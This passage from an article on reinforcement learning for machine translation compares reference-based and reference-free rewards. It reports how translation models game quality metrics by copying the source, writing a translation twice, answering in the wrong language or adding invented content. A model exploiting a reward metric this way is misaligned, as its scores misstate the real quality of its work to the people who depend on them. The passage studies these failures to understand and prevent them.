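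They also trained the same model in the ordinary way on human translations of the same sentences. After three passes through the data, this raised chrF++ by 1.27 points for Arabic, compared with 0.10 for GRPO. For Traditional Chinese, ordinary training gained 5.67 points and GRPO 5.07. For Basque, GRPO did slightly better, gaining 2.93 points compared with 2.48. How much references helped on this small dataset therefore depended heavily on the language.

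### What a reference would have exposed

A reference would have helped most against copying. A copied English source shares almost nothing with a Chinese reference, so BLEU would score it near zero. Learned metrics also rely heavily on the reference when they have one. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) measured this by corrupting the source and the reference separately. COMET's scores changed much less when the source was corrupted than when the reference was. XCOMET used the source more but still depended mainly on the reference. MetricX depended mostly on the reference for translation into English, but on average it depended about equally on both for translation out of English.

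The trick of writing the translation twice would also be much less useful, because the metric would already have a real reference. Repetition can still occur for other reasons, as it did when Wieting and colleagues trained on sentence similarity.

A reference gives less protection against output in the wrong language. In the experiment by He and colleagues, COMET compared NLLB's translations with human references but failed to detect the collapse. For Czech–Ukrainian, its score rose from 57.3 to 73.8 even though it was not part of the reward, while BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 30.1 and many outputs were in the wrong language. Liu and colleagues took a similar precaution in their tests by penalising wrong-language translations separately, although their metrics used references.

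Added content is a problem with or without a reference. MBR decoding with reference-based metrics chose the translation about the seller's stock, and challenge sets show that MetricX often scores invented continuations highly. BLEU penalises extra words, which may be why it helped as part of a reward. Reference-based COMET also gives wrong numbers only a small penalty.

Training without a reference does not always lead to collapse. Feng and colleagues used CometKiwi as their only quality reward for Chinese and English, and their models still scored 16 to 24 BLEU. The starting model may explain the difference. LLaMAX answered in the wrong language about 8% of the time before training began. A model translating between two languages it knows well would do this much less often, so the reward would rarely reinforce it.
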